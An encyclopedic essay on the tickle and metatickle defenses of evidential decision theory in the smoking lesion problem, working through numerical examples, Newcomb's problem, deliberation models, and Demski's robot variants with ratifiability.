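# The tickle defense of evidential decision theory in the smoking lesion problem

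## The smoking lesion problem and the two decision theories

The smoking lesion problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure what will follow from her choice. The problem is set in a world where smoking is harmless. Smokers get lung cancer far more often than non-smokers, but only because a lesion that some people have causes both smoking and lung cancer. An agent who knows all this, enjoys smoking and cannot check whether she has the lesion must decide whether to smoke.

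Nearly everyone who has written on the case thinks she should smoke. Evidential decision theory (EDT), one of the two leading accounts of rational choice, seems to imply that she should not, while its rival, causal decision theory (CDT), directly implies that she should. The tickle defense is a reply on behalf of EDT. Its name comes from the idea that the agent would feel the lesion's influence before acting, as a craving or "tickle". Once she notices the tickle, she already has evidence that she may have the lesion, and smoking gives her no further evidence of it. The philosopher Ellery Eells developed the argument most fully, in 1982.

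### A harmless habit and a common cause

Robert Nozick published the first case with this structure in 1969. He imagined someone who is deciding whether to go to graduate school and may carry a certain gene. People with the gene tend to be drawn to academic life, and they get a terrible disease in middle age (Neal, 2026, *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*). *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) credits the smoking version to Brian Skyrms in 1980.

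The smoking lesion story has a real precedent in the 1950s, when, according to the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, tobacco companies responded to the news about cancer rates by suggesting that a genetic disposition caused both the desire to smoke and the disease. The suggestion was false but coherent, and the companies clearly expected that anyone who believed it would keep smoking.

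Statements of the problem differ over how the lesion leads to smoking. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, it makes people love smoking. In a 2014 passage that Neal quotes, Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, says only that the lesion "tends to cause" smoking. The tickle defense depends on how the lesion leads to smoking, so the example below specifies this.

Half the population has the lesion, and exactly those people develop cancer. Ninety percent of people with the lesion have a desire to smoke, compared with 10% of people without it. Of those who have the desire, 90% smoke, compared with 10% of those who lack it. The lesion affects smoking only through the desire, so two people who both want to smoke are equally likely to do so, even if only one of them has the lesion. In a town of 1,000 people, the numbers are as follows.

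| | Desire, smokes | Desire, abstains | No desire, smokes | No desire, abstains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion (all get cancer) | 405 | 45 | 5 | 45 | 500 |
| No lesion (none get cancer) | 45 | 5 | 45 | 405 | 500 |

In the town, 410 of the 500 smokers and 90 of the 500 abstainers have the lesion. So the probability that a person has the lesion given that she smokes, written P(lesion | smoke), is 0.82, and P(lesion | abstain) is 0.18.

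The lesion is a common cause of smoking and cancer. It causes both, and neither causes the other. Hans Reichenbach defined this idea precisely in 1956, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* sets out his definition. When two events A and B occur together more often than they would by chance, P(A and B) is greater than P(A) × P(B). A common cause C is an earlier event that raises the probability of each and explains the excess. When C occurs, A and B are independent, so P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C), and they are also independent when C does not occur.

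Reichenbach's term for this is that C *screens off* A from B, meaning that once someone knows whether C occurred, learning A no longer changes the probability of B. In the town, the lesion screens off smoking from cancer. If smoking and cancer were unrelated, about 250 people would both smoke and have cancer, but 410 do. But among people with the lesion, everyone gets cancer whether or not they smoke, and among the rest nobody does. A doctor who had seen a patient's scan would therefore learn nothing more about her cancer from finding out that she smokes. The agent has not seen her scan, so her own smoking can still be evidence of cancer for her.

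### Two ways to weigh an act

Both theories rank acts by expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The theories differ in which probabilities they use.

A simple mistake explains why the probabilities need any care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and that she should therefore not study. She has overlooked that studying makes passing more likely. One remedy is to weight each outcome by its probability *given the act*, and this is what EDT does. Its classic statement is Richard Jeffrey's book *The Logic of Decision*. With the sum running over the possible states of the world S, and u for the utility of doing A when S holds, the evidential value of an act A is

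V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A and S).

An agent who maximizes V picks the act she would be most glad to learn she had chosen. This works well for the student, but conditional probabilities reflect every kind of evidence, including evidence that does not come from the act's effects. For example, if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some reason to expect heads on the next toss, although the first toss does not affect the second.

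CDT counts only what an act would bring about. There are several formulations; in the one that David Lewis proposed in 1981, the states are hypotheses about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does. Since she has no influence over which of these hypotheses is true, she weights them by their plain, unconditional probabilities:

U(A) = Σ P(S) × u(A and S).

*Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) places the two formulas side by side. They differ only in that the first uses P(S | A) where the second uses P(S). The smoking lesion problem needs only two states, one in which she has the lesion and one in which she does not.

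### The first calculation

Let smoking be worth +10 to the agent and cancer −100. Using the town's figures, an agent who follows EDT finds

V(smoke) = 10 − 100 × 0.82 = −72

V(abstain) = −100 × 0.18 = −18

and abstains. An agent who follows CDT uses the unconditional probability of the lesion, 0.5, for both acts:

U(smoke) = 10 − 100 × 0.5 = −40

U(abstain) = −100 × 0.5 = −50

She smokes, and would do so whatever probability she gave the lesion, not just 0.5, because changing that probability changes both values equally and leaves smoking 10 ahead. Smoking *dominates* abstaining, meaning that it is better by 10 whether or not she has the lesion.

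Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, interprets the two sets of numbers as a statistician would. He treats the case as ordinary confounding, in which a third factor produces a correlation between two others. On his reading, EDT's figures compare people who in fact smoke with people who do not. CDT's figures compare two hypothetical towns, one where an outside intervention makes everybody smoke and one where it makes everybody abstain, and five hundred people get cancer in each.

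The EDT calculation does not depend on where the correlation comes from. If smoking itself caused the cancer and the probabilities were still 0.82 and 0.18, the values would still be −72 and −18. The textbook chapter uses a similar example to press this point against EDT. An EDT agent should apparently respond to the tobacco companies' story as she would to the truth, by giving up smoking. That seems odd when she is certain that giving up does not protect her.

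The same calculation gives a general test. Write K for what the agent knows about herself. Her evidential values are then 10 − 100 × P(lesion | smoke, K) for smoking and −100 × P(lesion | abstain, K) for abstaining. Subtracting one from the other, an EDT agent smokes only if

10 > 100 × [P(lesion | smoke, K) − P(lesion | abstain, K)].

The difference in square brackets is the *residual correlation*, which is how much the act still changes the probability of the lesion after she has taken account of everything she knows about herself. With these stakes it has to be below 0.10, though it need not be zero. In the calculation above it was 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64, more than six times that limit.

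How small the correlation between smoking and cancer must be for EDT to recommend smoking depends on the stakes. Yudkowsky and Soares make smoking worth $1,000 and escaping death from cancer worth $1,000,000. Their EDT agent refrains if smoking raises her probability of cancer by more than a tenth of a percentage point. A defense that leaves a slight correlation could therefore succeed with the first set of payoffs and fail with the second.

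The way the first calculation reached 0.64 is also flawed. It treated the agent as a random resident of the town, and so left K empty. But smoking is worth +10 to her because she likes it and wants to do it. Her utilities reflect a desire that only half the residents share, while her probabilities come from all 1,000 residents, including the 450 who have neither the lesion nor the desire to smoke. Eells's argument starts from how adding this desire to K affects the residual correlation, and his critics doubt that she can always know enough about herself to add it.

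Sjölander observes that if the lesion affects neither the decision theory people follow nor their beliefs about the world, it cannot influence who smokes in a town where everyone follows EDT or CDT. This difficulty is close to the objection that the problem is ill-posed for an agent who knows her own policy.

### Newcomb's problem

The smoking lesion problem owes much of its importance to a stranger case, which Nozick introduced in the same 1969 paper and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast her choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that she would take that box alone. Nothing she does now can change the contents.

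| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Huttegger works the case through for a predictor who is right 90% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. If she values money in proportion to its amount, her evidential values are

V(one box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

V(both boxes) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

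so an EDT agent takes one box. A CDT agent takes both. Whatever the chance that the million is there, her act does not change it, and the second box adds $1,000 in either case.

The two theories disagree even when the predictor is much less accurate than this. The test from the smoking case applies here with different stakes, so an EDT agent takes both boxes only if $1,000 exceeds $1,000,000 times the difference her choice makes to the probability that the million is there. If the predictor is equally reliable about both choices, the theories disagree whenever its accuracy is above 50.05%, a threshold Neal also gives.

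In both problems, something already settled determines whether the agent gets a large good (no cancer, or the million), and she chooses whether to add a small, certain one (the pleasure of smoking, or the extra $1,000). Adding the small good is a sign that the large one is missing. Yet philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem much more than about the lesion. In the 2020 survey reported in PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 31% of the 1,071 philosophers who answered the Newcomb question accepted or leaned towards taking one box and 39% towards taking two, while 31% gave some other answer. Among 48 decision theorists, the split was 21% to 73%, according to a breakdown titled *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*. Neal knows of nobody who thinks the agent in the lesion problem should abstain. Even Ahmed, who has good reason to resist a counterexample to EDT, writes that "it seems clear that she should"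 smoke.

This contrast made the lesion useful to EDT's opponents. Newcomb's problem alone is a weak argument against EDT, because many people think that one-boxing is right. They can point out that one-boxers mostly leave with a million and two-boxers mostly leave with a thousand, and ask the two-boxer the question the argument is known for, "Why ain'cha rich?" Two-boxers usually reply that the predictor rewards irrational people, but to a one-boxer that reply assumes the point in dispute.

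The lesion case gives the critic a starting point that most people accept. Like one-boxers, abstainers in the imaginary town do better on average, and Neal imagines one of them taunting a smoker with cancer, "If you're so smart, why are ya dying?" The smoker can answer that she has the lesion through no fault of her own, and hardly anyone finds this evasive. If the abstainers' better results are no reason to abstain, the one-boxers' better results seem a weak reason to take one box. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, causal decision theorists go on to argue by analogy that because abstaining is plainly irrational and one-boxing has the same structure, one-boxing is irrational too.

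Yudkowsky and Soares reject that last step. They defend a third theory, on which an agent considers what would follow if her whole decision procedure gave a different output, and they argue that a predictor who models the agent's reasoning differs in a relevant way from a lesion that does not. But they agree that the agent should smoke, and they treat EDT's failure to recommend smoking as evidence against the theory that is independent of Newcomb's problem. An evidentialist could accept that the agent should abstain, but would then have to defend a choice that almost everyone finds absurd. The tickle defense instead denies that an EDT agent who knows her own mind would abstain.

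## Eells's argument and its critics

### From the tickle to the metatickle

The agent in the example wants to smoke and knows it, so she should compare herself with the 500 residents who share the desire, not with the whole town. Of the 450 who have the desire and smoke, 405 have the lesion. Of the 50 who have the desire and abstain, 45 have it. Both fractions are 0.9, so once she counts the desire among the things she knows about herself, her evidential values are

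V(smoke) = 10 − 100 × 0.9 = −80

V(abstain) = −100 × 0.9 = −90

and EDT recommends smoking. Both values are worse than in the first calculation, because the desire is bad news. But it is bad news whichever act she chooses, and the residual correlation has fallen from 0.64 to zero. As *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* points out, the absence of a desire is informative in the same way. A resident without one has the lesion with probability 0.1, whether or not she smokes.

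Neal finds the tickle defense "perhaps too clever". He suspects that people who say the agent should smoke are reasoning causally, and that the tickle is a way to justify their answer afterward without mentioning causes. He may be right about how people reason, but the calculation does not depend on that.

A more serious limitation is that the simple defense works only if the agent can notice a craving. The lesion might instead make her slightly more optimistic about how relaxing a cigarette would be. In *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), Eells therefore looked for evidence that a rational agent would always have. He called it a *metatickle*, a proposition T that states her own beliefs and desires. His argument has three premises.

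1. A common cause can lead a rational agent to the symptomatic act (the act that indicates its presence, here smoking) only by giving her beliefs and desires that make this act the best one on a rational evaluation.
2. The agent believes premise 1.
3. She knows what her beliefs and desires are, so she is certain of T.

Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the steps from these premises to Eells's conclusion. By the first two premises, the agent thinks that among people with exactly her beliefs and desires, the lesion makes no difference to who smokes:

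P(smoke | T and lesion) = P(smoke | T and no lesion).

Independence works in both directions, so smoking makes no difference to the probability of the lesion either:

P(lesion | T and smoke) = P(lesion | T and abstain).

Since she already knows T, no correlation remains between smoking and the lesion. Premise 2 is needed because the calculation uses her probabilities. If she wrongly thought that the lesion worked in some other way, smoking would still be evidence of the lesion for her.

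In the town, everyone with the lesion gets cancer and nobody else does, so Eells's argument needs no further assumption. If the lesion only made cancer more likely, Eells would also have to assume that the lesion screens off smoking from cancer, meaning that once we know whether someone has the lesion, smoking is no further evidence about cancer. This assumption would fail if the lesion occasionally flared up, and a flare-up both strengthened the craving and started a tumor. Smokers with the lesion would then get more cancer than nonsmokers with the lesion.

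Eells and Sober (1986), in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, defend EDT without that assumption. They rely on claims about rational deliberation rather than about how causes behave. A flare-up, like the lesion, can affect a rational agent's choice only through her beliefs, desires and deliberation. If she knows these, she learns nothing more about cancer from her choice, whether or not the lesion screens off its effects from each other.

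### Causes that bypass desire

If the lesion influences smoking in any way other than through the agent's beliefs and desires, premise 1 is false and some correlation remains, and the amount matters. Of the 500 people with the desire, 450 have the lesion. Suppose 90% of those 450 smoke. The table shows the results for different numbers of smokers among the other 50.

| Smokers among those with the desire but no lesion | P(lesion) if she smokes | P(lesion) if she abstains | Residual correlation | V(smoke) | V(abstain) |
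|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0 | −80.0 | −90.0 |
| 85% | 0.905 | 0.857 | 0.048 | −80.5 | −85.7 |
| 30% | 0.964 | 0.563 | 0.402 | −86.4 | −56.3 |

An EDT agent smokes in the first two cases and abstains in the third. She switches at about 79%, where the residual correlation reaches the limit of 0.10. With the much higher stakes that Yudkowsky and Soares use, she would also abstain at 85%.

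The lesion might bypass desire by changing which decision rule people follow, perhaps by turning them into followers of CDT, who then smoke. Nozick discussed a case of this kind in 1969, and both Eells and Ahmed rejected the possibility, for different reasons. Eells argued that a rational agent's choice of decision rule comes from whatever made her rational, such as her training and genetic make-up, and that this influence would overwhelm any effect of the common cause.

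Ahmed argues, in a passage Neal quotes from Ahmed's 2014 book, that if the case is at all realistic, the lesion also makes people who have never heard of it smoke more. But EDT and CDT give different advice only to people who think smoking is a sign of the lesion. A lesion that worked by changing people's decision rules would not affect how much anyone else smokes, so it could not explain why smoking and cancer are correlated in the whole population.

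Neal replies with a story about a different population. Everyone in it wants to smoke, and everyone once believed, wrongly, that smoking and cancer were correlated but not causally connected. Some people smoked and others refrained. Researchers later discovered that the two really were correlated. A trial that assigned people at random to smoke or abstain found no effect on cancer, and interviews found no difference between the beliefs and desires of smokers and non-smokers. All of this is now common knowledge. The only remaining explanation for the correlation seems to be that something affects both cancer and the decision rule people use. Neal argues against Eells that a general disposition to be rational is not enough to rule this out. It would also have to be impossible for anyone in the population to make a mistake about decision theory, yet people have made such mistakes for decades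 while thinking carefully about Newcomb's problem.

Ahmed's argument is convincing for a town where most people know nothing about the lesion. Neal calls his own story "rather implausible", but it is coherent, and a thought experiment needs little more than that. Whether the story refutes EDT is less clear, because that also depends on the judgment that the agent in the story should smoke. Neal thinks she should. He imagines someone who notices that rational people get more cancer than irrational ones, and asks whether she could expect to avoid cancer by acting irrationally. He accepts that an evidentialist might answer differently, and he leaves open whether EDT has some other way to recommend smoking here. It might if the agent also knows which decision rule she follows, because she would then have that evidence about her cancer risk before she acts.

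The lesion could also interfere after the agent has chosen. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen raised this problem with a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both confess. The prisoners think alike, and each believes that whatever might stop him from carrying out his decision would probably affect the other in the same way. However well he knows his own mind, his action is therefore still evidence about what the other does. The same problem would arise in the smoking case if some people resolved to abstain but smoked anyway, and most of them had the lesion.

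Eells and Sober assume that the agent regards the direction of any such slip as random with respect to the outcome. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, puts a similar condition into symbols. With T for the agent's beliefs and desires, it is

P(smokes and chose to abstain | T and lesion) = P(abstains and chose to smoke | T and lesion),

with a matching equation for people without the lesion. Slips in the two directions then cancel out. The same proportion of people smoke as chose to smoke, with or without the lesion, so the act carries no more news than the choice did.

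Eells and Sober defend the assumption by arguing that if an agent thinks her act will match the hidden state however she deliberates, she should not regard her situation as one that calls for decision theory. They add that even weaker interference makes decision theory inappropriate to a corresponding degree, so EDT goes wrong only to the extent that no decision theory should have been applied. Armendt accepts their argument for the extreme case, but holds that a theory of rational choice should guide the agent's choice as long as deliberation can still affect what she does.

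His objection seems right. A person who fails to act on her choice one time in ten still has good reason to think about whether to smoke. An evidentialist could instead apply EDT to choices rather than completed acts, since on Eells and Sober's premises the choice itself provides no evidence about the lesion. That would preserve the recommendation to smoke, but it changes what EDT evaluates.

### Agents who do not know their own minds

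Premise 3 requires much self-knowledge. David Lewis made this his main objection in *Causal Decision Theory* (1981). He granted that the defense succeeds for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes knowing one's own mind. But he thought a decision theory should also cover agents who are only partly rational. Such an agent may be influenced by something other than her beliefs and desires, or may be unable to "quite tell the strengths" of those beliefs and desires before she acts.

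The second possibility is that the lesion strengthens the desire to smoke, and people with stronger desires smoke more often. This requires no strange influence on decision rules. An agent who can tell that she wants to smoke, but not how much, could then face exactly the figures in the last row of the table. Smoking would be evidence that her desire was strong, and so evidence of the lesion. Under EDT, she would have to abstain even though the lesion works entirely through desire, as premise 1 requires.

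Huttegger replies first that every decision theory idealizes the agent. CDT, for example, requires her to weigh all the relevant causal relationships, which she may also be unable to do. He argues that to compare the theories as guides to action, we should compare the best version of each and ask separately whether people can follow it. He also argues, following the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, that an agent can know her own beliefs without being able to state them, because if beliefs can be unconscious, so can beliefs about beliefs.

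The comparison with CDT is less persuasive in the smoking case, where the agent already knows the causal facts. CDT recommends smoking however poorly she knows herself, because smoking dominates. EDT recommends it only if she knows herself well enough to bring the residual correlation below 0.10. Eells partly conceded this point in a 1985 passage, quoted in Sobel's *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986), where he accepted that a decision theory should ideally also work for "less sophisticated agents".

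Eells also replied to Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's 1983 paper, *Where the Tickle Defense Goes Wrong*. A 1985 collection reprinted the paper with a postscript on the metatickle and included Eells's reply.

### Beliefs that change during deliberation

Even an agent with perfect self-knowledge changes her beliefs as she deliberates. When she starts to lean towards smoking, the leaning is a sign of the lesion, so she becomes more confident that she has it. It is therefore unclear which of her changing beliefs the metatickle should describe. Huttegger considers this the most glaring gap in the argument.

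Richard Jeffrey, whose formulation of EDT Eells was defending, proposed an answer in 1981. An agent acts on the beliefs and desires she has at the end of deliberation, so those are the ones that count. Her act would be news to her at the start, but by the end she knows what she has decided and why, and carrying it out gives her no further evidence about the hidden state. This idea led Jeffrey to require that a choice be ratifiable, but he did not explain how an agent gets from her initial beliefs to her final ones.

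Brian Skyrms tried to fill this in with a model of deliberation, which he applied to Newcomb's problem. The agent starts with some probability that she will take both boxes. This probability is evidence about whether the million is there, so it affects the evidential value of each act, which in turn affects how likely she thinks she is to choose it. She repeats this process, and each time the act with the higher value becomes more probable. Deliberation stops when the two values are equal.

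If the probability of the million stayed at 0.9 given one-boxing and 0.1 given two-boxing, the agent would move towards one-boxing. Skyrms represented Eells's idea by letting the remaining correlation shrink smoothly to zero as she became certain of either choice.

The model can also be applied to the smoking case. Let p be the agent's probability that she will smoke, and suppose, for illustration, that the residual correlation is 0.64 × 4p(1 − p), which is 0.64 when p is 0.5 and zero when p is 0 or 1. An undecided agent finds abstaining better, so p falls, and the correlation falls with it. When p reaches about 0.04, the correlation is down to 0.10 and the two acts look equally good. If p fell any further, smoking would look better and p would rise again. She therefore remains nearly resolved to abstain but, as Skyrms wrote of the corresponding one-boxer, "never free of those nagging Eellsian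 doubts". She becomes certain that she will smoke only if p starts above about 0.96.

The self-knowledge that was supposed to make evidential and causal decision theory agree therefore comes too late. The correlation disappears only once the agent is certain what she will do, and by then it has already led her most of the way towards abstaining.

Eells replied in 1984 with a model in which the agent also feels some urgency to decide, which keeps her from lingering in indecision. He argued that she would then take both boxes. Huttegger objects that her urgency is not among the beliefs and desires that EDT uses, so Eells had in effect proposed a new decision theory. Huttegger also doubts that urgency would favor two-boxing. The smoking example supports this doubt, since someone who is 96% of the way to abstaining and in a hurry would more naturally abstain.

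Huttegger keeps Skyrms's rule that deliberation moves towards the act that currently looks better, but drops the assumption that the residual correlation between the act and the hidden state depends on how certain the agent is of her choice. In his model, the correlation shrinks separately, as she learns about her own inclinations, and it keeps shrinking even when the two acts look equally good. He argues that she has no reason to stop thinking at that point, because there may be more to learn as long as her act is still evidence about the hidden state.

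An agent in his model may begin by leaning towards taking one box. As the correlation weakens, she changes direction and ends up certain that she will take both. In the smoking case, this reversal happens once the correlation drops below 0.10, even if it doesn't reach zero.

This shows that Skyrms's obstacle can be avoided, but not that real deliberation works this way. The model assumes that reflection weakens the correlation, which is much of what the critics dispute. Huttegger accepts that reflection sometimes won't weaken it, for example if the agent believes that the predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she does.

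In that case, he says, she does not see herself as acting *with integrity*, meaning that her choice depends only on her beliefs, her utilities and the decision rule she accepts. He treats such cases as special because the agent does not expect to be fully in control of what she does. A CDT agent could be in the same position, but would still take both boxes. This considerably narrows his disagreement with Lewis. Both accept that the defense works for agents whose reasons fully explain their choices, but they differ over how much other agents matter.

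### Problems without a dominant act

Eells wanted EDT to agree with CDT in general, not only about smoking. This is harder to achieve when neither act is better in every state. In Sobel's "Popcorn Problem", a man at the cinema would like some popcorn but is nearly sure that it has sold out. He also believes that when there is popcorn, and only then, the screen flashes a signal too briefly for him to notice, and that he will go to the lobby if and only if the signal influences him. Going to the lobby would therefore be strong evidence that there is popcorn.

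EDT favors going to the lobby, and as the man becomes more confident that he will go, he becomes more confident that there is popcorn. Sobel grants that deliberation might remove the correlation. By then, however, the man would be convinced that there is popcorn whatever he does, and EDT would still recommend going. Sobel thinks the man clearly should stay in his seat. In *The popcorn problem*, Eells (1989) argues that this is not a genuine counterexample.

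Khan finds a related difficulty in Huttegger's model, using the Death in Damascus problem. A woman in Damascus learns that Death is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo, and she dies if Death is waiting where she ends up. Death has already predicted where she will be, and is very reliable. Surviving raises her utility by 10, and fleeing lowers it by 1.

| | Death waits in Damascus | Death waits in Aleppo |
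|---|---|---|
| She stays | 0 | 10 |
| She flees | 9 | −1 |

According to ordinary EDT, she should stay, because she will probably die either way and can at least save the cost of the journey. CDT's advice is unstable, because as soon as she favors one city, she has reason to think Death is there and the other would be safer. If Death's predictions are 99% reliable, she should use a random device that makes her flee with probability 0.474, according to one deliberative version of CDT due to James Joyce.

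At the start, her probability that Death is in Aleppo is 0.01 if she stays and 0.99 if she flees. Self-knowledge is supposed to make these two probabilities equal, but the argument does not determine their common value. If both become 0.5, staying is worth 5 and fleeing 4, so she stays. If both become 0.01, staying is worth 0.1 and fleeing 8.9, so she flees.

Khan considers meeting halfway more plausible, because both starting numbers reflect the same reliability. The sum of the two probabilities then never changes, so the agent stays if it is above 0.9 and flees if it is below. To end with Joyce's 0.474, she would have to start with exactly that probability of fleeing and a sum of exactly 0.9. Other ways of bringing the numbers together can also lead to 0.474, but only if they are timed precisely.

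The smoking lesion problem does not have this weakness. Khan shows that in problems with its payoff structure, the choice depends on the difference between the two conditional probabilities (the residual correlation), not on their sum. Once self-knowledge makes the two probabilities equal, smoking is better by 10, whatever their shared value.

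## Demski's version for agents that know their own policy

### A population that follows EDT

Eells and his critics accepted that smokers have the lesion more often than abstainers, and argued about whether this gives an agent who knows her own mind a reason to abstain. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the problem itself is ill-posed. In *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017), he points out that the correlation depends on how people decide. If everyone follows EDT, and EDT recommends abstaining, then nobody smokes, with or without the lesion, so there is no correlation and no reason to abstain.

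The statistics might instead come from people who don't follow EDT. But then the agent needs a reason to think her own choice follows the same pattern as theirs, and Sjölander's observation about a town of EDT agents suggests she has none.

Demski set out to build a steelman of the case against EDT, meaning the strongest version of an argument he doubted. This required agents who follow EDT but whose acts are still evidence of something bad, so he limited what the agents know about themselves.

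### Robots that cannot see their own desires

Demski imagines equal numbers of two types of robot. Smoke-lovers value smoking at +10, while the others value it at −1 because cigarettes cost money. Both types value being destroyed at −100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes. The robots know all this, but they can't see the list.

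Each robot has an epistemic module and a decision module. The epistemic module holds the robot's beliefs about the world but has no access to the robot's utility function. The decision module combines those beliefs with the utility function to pick an act. Because the epistemic module cannot observe the decision module at work, the robot acts on its desires without knowing what they are and never feels a tickle.

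| | Destroyed | Not destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | +10 |
| Smoke-lover abstains | −100 | 0 |
| Other robot smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Other robot abstains | −100 | 0 |

The robots also use epsilon-exploration, taking every available act with at least a tiny probability. Probabilities conditional on smoking are therefore defined even if no robot wants to smoke.

Suppose first that robots smoke only when exploring. Smoking is then no evidence of type, so a smoke-lover values it at 10 − 100 × 0.5 = −40 and abstaining at −50, and it starts to smoke. But if all smoke-lovers smoked, smoking would be almost conclusive evidence of being one. It would be worth about −90 and abstaining about 0, so they would stop. The population settles where a smoke-lover is indifferent. Nearly all robots abstain at that point, so abstaining is still worth about −50, and the condition is

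10 − 100 × P(smoke-lover | smoke) = −50,

which gives P(smoke-lover | smoke) = 0.6. The other robots value smoking at −61 and smoke only when exploring. Three smoke-lovers must therefore smoke for every two of the others, so smoke-lovers smoke only 1.5 times as often as the exploration rate. If that rate is 1%, about 15 in every 1,000 smoke-lovers smoke.

A commenter worked out the result for other mixtures and checked it with a simulation. If smoke-lovers make up a share n of the robots, and n is below 0.9, their smoking rate is the exploration rate multiplied by 1 + 1/(9n − 10n²). Above 0.9, smoking becomes common because a robot that abstains has little chance of being the other type. When smoke-lovers make up 95% of the robots, about 53% of them smoke.

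CDT smoke-lovers smoke, since −40 is better than −50 and smoking doesn't put anyone on the hunter's list. EDT leaves nearly every smoke-lover 10 worse off without saving any of them from the hunter.

Introspection would remove the problem. A smoke-lover that could see its own utility function would know that the hunter was coming, so it would value smoking at −90 and abstaining at −100, and would smoke under EDT too. The robots are an exact version of Lewis's objection about agents with poor self-knowledge. Demski concedes that they are badly designed, but he thinks people are sometimes ignorant of their own values in a similar way.

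### Payoffs that CDT gets wrong

Johannes Treutlein replied that the same ignorance can mislead CDT. In his variant, later nicknamed the "suicidal" smoking lesion, the robots don't care whether the hunter destroys them. Smoking gives a smoke-lover 10, but unless the hunter destroys it first, it then gets sick and loses 100, for a net of −90. Abstaining is worth 0. The other robots lose 100 by smoking, whether or not the hunter destroys them.

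The hunter still destroys every smoke-lover, so each of them would gain by smoking. A CDT smoke-lover doesn't know its type, and finds

U(smoke) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40,

so it abstains. An EDT smoke-lover reasons that only a smoke-lover would choose to smoke. Conditional on smoking it is almost certain of its type, V(smoke) is about +10, and it smokes.

EDT does better only where smoke-lovers already smoke. If all the other robots smoked only when exploring, smoking would be no evidence of a robot's type, so EDT would also value it at −40 and no smoke-lover would start.

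Another commenter defended CDT with a story that has the same payoffs. A magic sword helps good people do heroic things but gives evil people an incurable itch, and nobody knows which kind of person they are. Someone who thinks she is as likely to be evil as good should leave the sword alone. She might feel a warm glow at the thought of wielding it and conclude that she is good, but the problem rules out such introspection.

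Treutlein himself suspected that the robots' calculations were inconsistent. A smoke-lover considers that it might be the other type, but values that possibility with a smoke-lover's utilities. If it used each type's own utilities, both types would calculate the same values and act alike, so smoking would not be evidence of a robot's type. In Demski's original example, every robot would then value smoking at 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5 and abstaining at −50, so all of them would smoke under either theory. This is a strong objection to using the robots against EDT, since their trouble may come from how they combine beliefs and desires.

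### Choices that survive being known

Treutlein's variant nearly persuaded Demski to give up on CDT. Demski thought that EDT wrongly treats evidence as influence, but that CDT discards useful evidence in avoiding this mistake. His example is an absent-minded football fan who can't remember which team she supports. When she buys a team's mug on impulse, it is almost always her own team's. She would love that mug and hate any other. EDT recommends buying, because her picking a mug is good evidence that it is her team's. CDT ignores that evidence, and with several teams' mugs on the shelf, each is more likely to be wrong than right, so if she follows CDT she buys nothing.

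Demski proposed a rule that uses the evidence without treating it as influence. The agent supposes that she will choose act A and updates her beliefs on that. Keeping those beliefs fixed, she asks whether any other act would cause a better result. She may choose A only if

E[U | A chosen, do(A)] ≥ E[U | A chosen, do(B)] for every alternative B,

where do(B) means that an intervention makes her do B.

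In the original robot example, only smoking passes this test for a smoke-lover, because smoking is worth 10 more than abstaining whichever act the robot supposes it will choose. In Treutlein's variant, both acts pass. A smoke-lover that supposes it will smoke is sure it will be destroyed, so it prefers to smoke. One that supposes it will abstain remains unsure of its type, so it judges smoking too dangerous.

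Demski later realized that his rule was Jeffrey's requirement that a choice be *ratifiable*, meaning that it still looks best once the agent assumes she will make it. Jeffrey had introduced the requirement to make EDT agree with CDT, whereas Demski had reached it by trying to give CDT some of EDT's sensitivity to evidence.

When several choices are ratifiable, picking the one with the highest expected value can bring back EDT's original mistake. Suppose that Treutlein's smoke-lovers also hate being smoke-lovers, and lose 1,000 utility for being one. Abstaining then looks much better because a robot that abstains might be the other type, even though abstaining can't change its type. Demski found no good general way to choose among ratifiable options.

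Sometimes no single act is ratifiable. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If the player who wants them to differ expects to show heads, and thinks her opponent can predict this, she would rather show tails. If she expects to show tails, she would rather show heads. Demski solves this by letting agents choose a *mixed strategy*, a probability for each act, and then act at random with those probabilities. Here the stable choice is 50% for each side of the coin. The agent knows her strategy before she acts, but she doesn't know which side she will show.

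### What an EDT agent learns from its random draw

Demski's strong version of the tickle defense assumes that an EDT agent knows its own policy, including how often it explores. The only thing the agent doesn't know about its choice is the outcome of its random draw, so its act can give it evidence only about things connected with the draw.

Suppose an agent in the smoking lesion problem knows that her policy is to smoke 99% of the time. The lesion may have helped to produce this policy, but it doesn't affect the random draw that selects her act. If she abstains, she learns only that an unlikely draw came up. The probability of the lesion is the same for both acts, so the residual correlation is zero and smoking is better by 10. A policy of abstaining 99% of the time would not be stable, because an agent who knew she had it would also find smoking better by 10.

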